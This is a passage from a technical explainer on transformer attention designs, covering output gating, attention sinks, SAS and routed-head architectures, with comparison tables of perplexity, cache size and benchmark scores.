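SAS adds less than about half a percent to the parameters in its simplest form, but it adds much more computation. For each pair of tokens, 36 heads need 36 × (96 + 64) = 5,760 multiply-adds, compared with 1,536 for the original 12. Zheng and colleagues estimate that SAS needs about 40 percent fewer training tokens, because it comes close to the ordinary model's final perplexity after 30,000 steps instead of 50,000. But at the step times they measured for the smallest model, those 30,000 steps take longer than 50,000 steps of the ordinary model.

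Storing the expanded keys and values would also enlarge the cache during generation, from 1,536 to 5,760 numbers per token in each layer. The program could store the original 12 sets instead, but it would then have to expand them again for every new token.

### Gating each head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, let the reading token filter what each head delivers. After a head has averaged its value vectors into z_i, the layer multiplies the result by a gate:

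g_i = σ(x_i W_G)

z_i' = z_i ⊙ g_i

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the elementwise version, W_G has D rows and d columns, so the gate has a separate number for each of the head's d outputs. A headwise gate has one number for the whole head.

#### Why an elementwise gate lifts the rank bound

With an elementwise gate, the message from token j to token i in one head is

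m_ij = a_ij (v_j ⊙ g_i) W_O

The part in brackets now depends on the reader as well as the source token, so two readers can keep different parts of the same value. Suppose the value of "Maria" is again (1, 1), for "singular" and "female", and W_O passes both numbers on unchanged. If "office" has the gate (0.9, 0.1), "lost" has the gate (0.1, 0.9), and both give "Maria" an attention weight of 0.5, they receive the messages (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45). Neither message is a multiple of the other, although both come from one head.

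For r readers, the stacked messages are

M_j = A G V W_O

A is a diagonal matrix of the readers' attention weights, V is a diagonal matrix of the d numbers in v_j, and G is an r-by-d matrix whose rows are the readers' gates. If the readers have sufficiently different gates and v_j has no zeros, this product can have rank d. With H heads, the limit rises from H to the smaller of Hd and the model width. In a layer the size of GPT-3's, the limit would be 12,288 directions instead of 96.

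A headwise gate doesn't lift the bound, because it only scales everything a receiving token gets from the head. A gate computed from the source token doesn't lift it either, because every receiving token gets the same filtered value. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) proves that a single-number gate on each source is equivalent to changing the attention weights and then scaling the head's output.

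An elementwise gate filters the head's average, so it treats all source tokens alike. If "office" attends to "Maria" and another noun in the same head, the gate can't keep one noun's grammatical number and discard the other's. It also can't reverse a value's sign. Its advantage over the feed-forward filter discussed earlier is that it mostly removes unwanted features before the update enters the residual stream.

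#### How much of the gain comes from extra directions?

Qiu and colleagues compared gates in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token. Each layer has 32 query heads and four KV heads of dimension 128. They trained each version of the model on 400 billion tokens.

| Change | Added parameters (millions) | Most directions per source token | Perplexity |
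|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32 | 6.026 |
| 16 more query heads | 201 | 48 | 5.953 |
| Elementwise gate | 201 | Model width | 5.761 |
| Headwise gate | 1.6 | 32 | 5.792 |
| Elementwise gate from the source token | 25 | 32 | 5.820 |
| Normalised head outputs | Almost 0 | 32 | 5.847 |
| Same gate for every input | Almost 0 | 32 | 5.917 |

The elementwise gate lowered perplexity by 0.265, more than three times as much as 16 extra query heads with the same number of parameters. It needs no extra KV cache, and its computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Qiu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 2 percent.

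But the headwise gate achieved 88 percent of this improvement, even though it leaves the rank bound in place. Normalising each head's output achieved about two thirds of it, and this also only rescales a reader's messages, apart from fixed factors shared by all readers. So most of the benefit in this model can't come from sending more distinct updates.

Qiu and colleagues credit two other effects. The gate adds a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, and most gates are nearly closed, so the reading token can discard irrelevant information. When they restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, perplexity rose to 5.900. Part of the gain may also come from easier training. A gate that is the same for every input still lowered perplexity, even though it could be folded into the output matrix and so adds nothing that an ordinary layer can't compute.

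The ability to close a gate also changes where heads attend. In the ungated model, 46.7 percent of attention went to the first token of the text. This pattern, called an attention sink, seems to serve the same purpose as attention to the separator token in BERT. The first token's share fell to 7.3 percent with headwise gates and 4.8 percent with elementwise ones.

The two gates compared differently in a 48-layer model without experts. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward layers of this 1.7-billion-parameter model to offset the parameters in the gates. Headwise gates lowered perplexity from 7.421 to 7.370, while elementwise gates lowered it to 7.288, more than twice the improvement. But the headwise model scored higher than the elementwise one on four of six benchmarks, including 53.83 against 52.44 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so it remains unclear whether the extra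 directions help.

Some evidence suggests that gated models use more directions. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters with and without elementwise gates. The effective rank of the token vectors, an estimate of how many directions they use, was 185.0 with gates and 111.2 without. But this does not measure the messages from one source token. The gated model also gave the first token about a thirteenth as much attention, which could itself have made the vectors more varied.

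### Choosing a few heads for each token

A layer can also contain many heads but run only a few of them for each token. A small router scores the heads from the token's vector and picks a set S(i) of K heads, and the layer adds up only their outputs:

update_i = Σ g_i^h z_i^h W_O^h, summed over the heads h in S(i)

Here g_i^h is the router's weight for the head. *Mixture of Attention Heads* (2022) was an early design of this kind. In *MoH* (2024), every token keeps keys and values for all H heads, so the KV cache is no smaller than in ordinary attention. The router can select different heads for different readers, so one token can send updates in up to H directions while each reader computes only K heads. The paper reports that activating 50 to 90 percent of the heads gives better results than ordinary attention.

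The effects of routing and gating are easy to confuse in such tests because the router's weights also act as headwise gates. Qiu and colleagues found that SwitchHead, another routed design, kept much of its advantage with only one expert to choose from. The gate alone must have produced that part of the gain.

#### Routing within groups that share keys and values

*Grouped Query Experts* (Tripathi and Kumar, 2026) applies routing to grouped-query attention. The model has 16 query heads and eight KV heads, and the router picks one of the two query heads in each group. One more head runs for every token, so nine of the 16 are active. The two heads in a group share the same values and, for their main output, the same slice of the output matrix, so choosing between them mainly changes which tokens a token attends to rather than what it copies from them.

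In models of 250 million parameters, this design averaged 56.04 percent on three benchmarks, against 55.86 with all 16 heads active. Tripathi and Kumar describe this as a match rather than an improvement. Simpler versions of the routing scored 55.18 and 55.43. The KV cache stayed the same size, but the model processed prompts of 4,000 tokens or more about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

#### Routing that also shrinks the cache

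*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, September 2026) proposed a design in which the router also determines what is stored. Each token has keys and values only in the K heads, out of H, that the router selects for it, and a later token can attend to it only through heads selected for both. For a text of L tokens, a layer stores LK key-value pairs, and each new token reads about LK² / H of them.

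They trained models with 0.6 to 1.2 billion parameters on 24 billion tokens. The table shows the average scores on ten short tasks and on eight long-text tasks from LongBench. The cache figures are relative to the 32-head model.

| Layer | Stored keys and values | Read per new token | Most directions per source token | Short tasks | Long-text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 heads | 1 | 1 | 32 | 39.73 | 32.14 |
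| 8 heads | 1/4 | 1/4 | 8 | 37.78 | 28.50 |
| 32 query heads, 8 KV heads | 1/4 | 1/4 | 32 | 38.20 | 30.90 |
| 8 of 32 heads per token | 1/4 | 1/16 | 8 | 40.47 | 32.73 |

The routed model clearly beat the eight-head model, although a token can send updates in at most eight directions in either. The routed model selects eight heads for each token from a pool of 32, which also gives it four times as many attention parameters. Fu and colleagues added gates to the ordinary models too, so gating alone doesn't explain the difference.

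The lead over the full 32-head model is less secure. On short tasks, it comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the routed model scored 55.38 percent and the full model 46.64. Without BoolQ, the routed model averages 38.82 and the full model 38.96. On long texts, the lead depends on numbering positions separately within each head. With ordinary position numbering, the routed model scored 31.05 on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, below the full model's 32.14.

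Routing can also cut the connection between two tokens. If each token chose eight of 32 heads at random, two tokens would share two heads on average, but 7 percent of pairs would share none and could not exchange anything in that layer. With four heads per token, 57 percent of pairs would share none. A trained router doesn't choose at random, but missing links between neighbours seem to matter. When Fu and colleagues added four heads that always attend to the latest 128 tokens, the average score on short tasks rose to 42.93.

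### Which gains hold at large scale

| Design | Largest controlled comparison described above |
|---|---|
| Talking heads | T5-base, width 768 |
| SAS | 2.7 billion parameters |
| Output gates | 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens |
| Routing within groups | 250 million parameters, 30 billion tokens |
| Routing that shrinks the cache | 1.2 billion parameters, 24 billion tokens |

Output gates have by far the strongest support. Qiu and colleagues also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 3.5 trillion tokens, where the elementwise gate lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130. On RULER's long-text tasks, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, their training length (79.77 with the gate and 79.50 without). After an adjustment to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 at that length and the ungated model scored 31.65.

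Several large models released in 2026 use such gates. Alibaba's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* has gated attention in 15 of its 60 layers, according to its model card, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces the gate to work by Qiu and colleagues. *Motif 3* (2026) describes an elementwise gate computed from a compressed form of the query. Kimi K3's latent-attention layers also have gates.

The effect on attention sinks may not appear in very small models. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin could not reproduce it in models of about one million parameters (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026).
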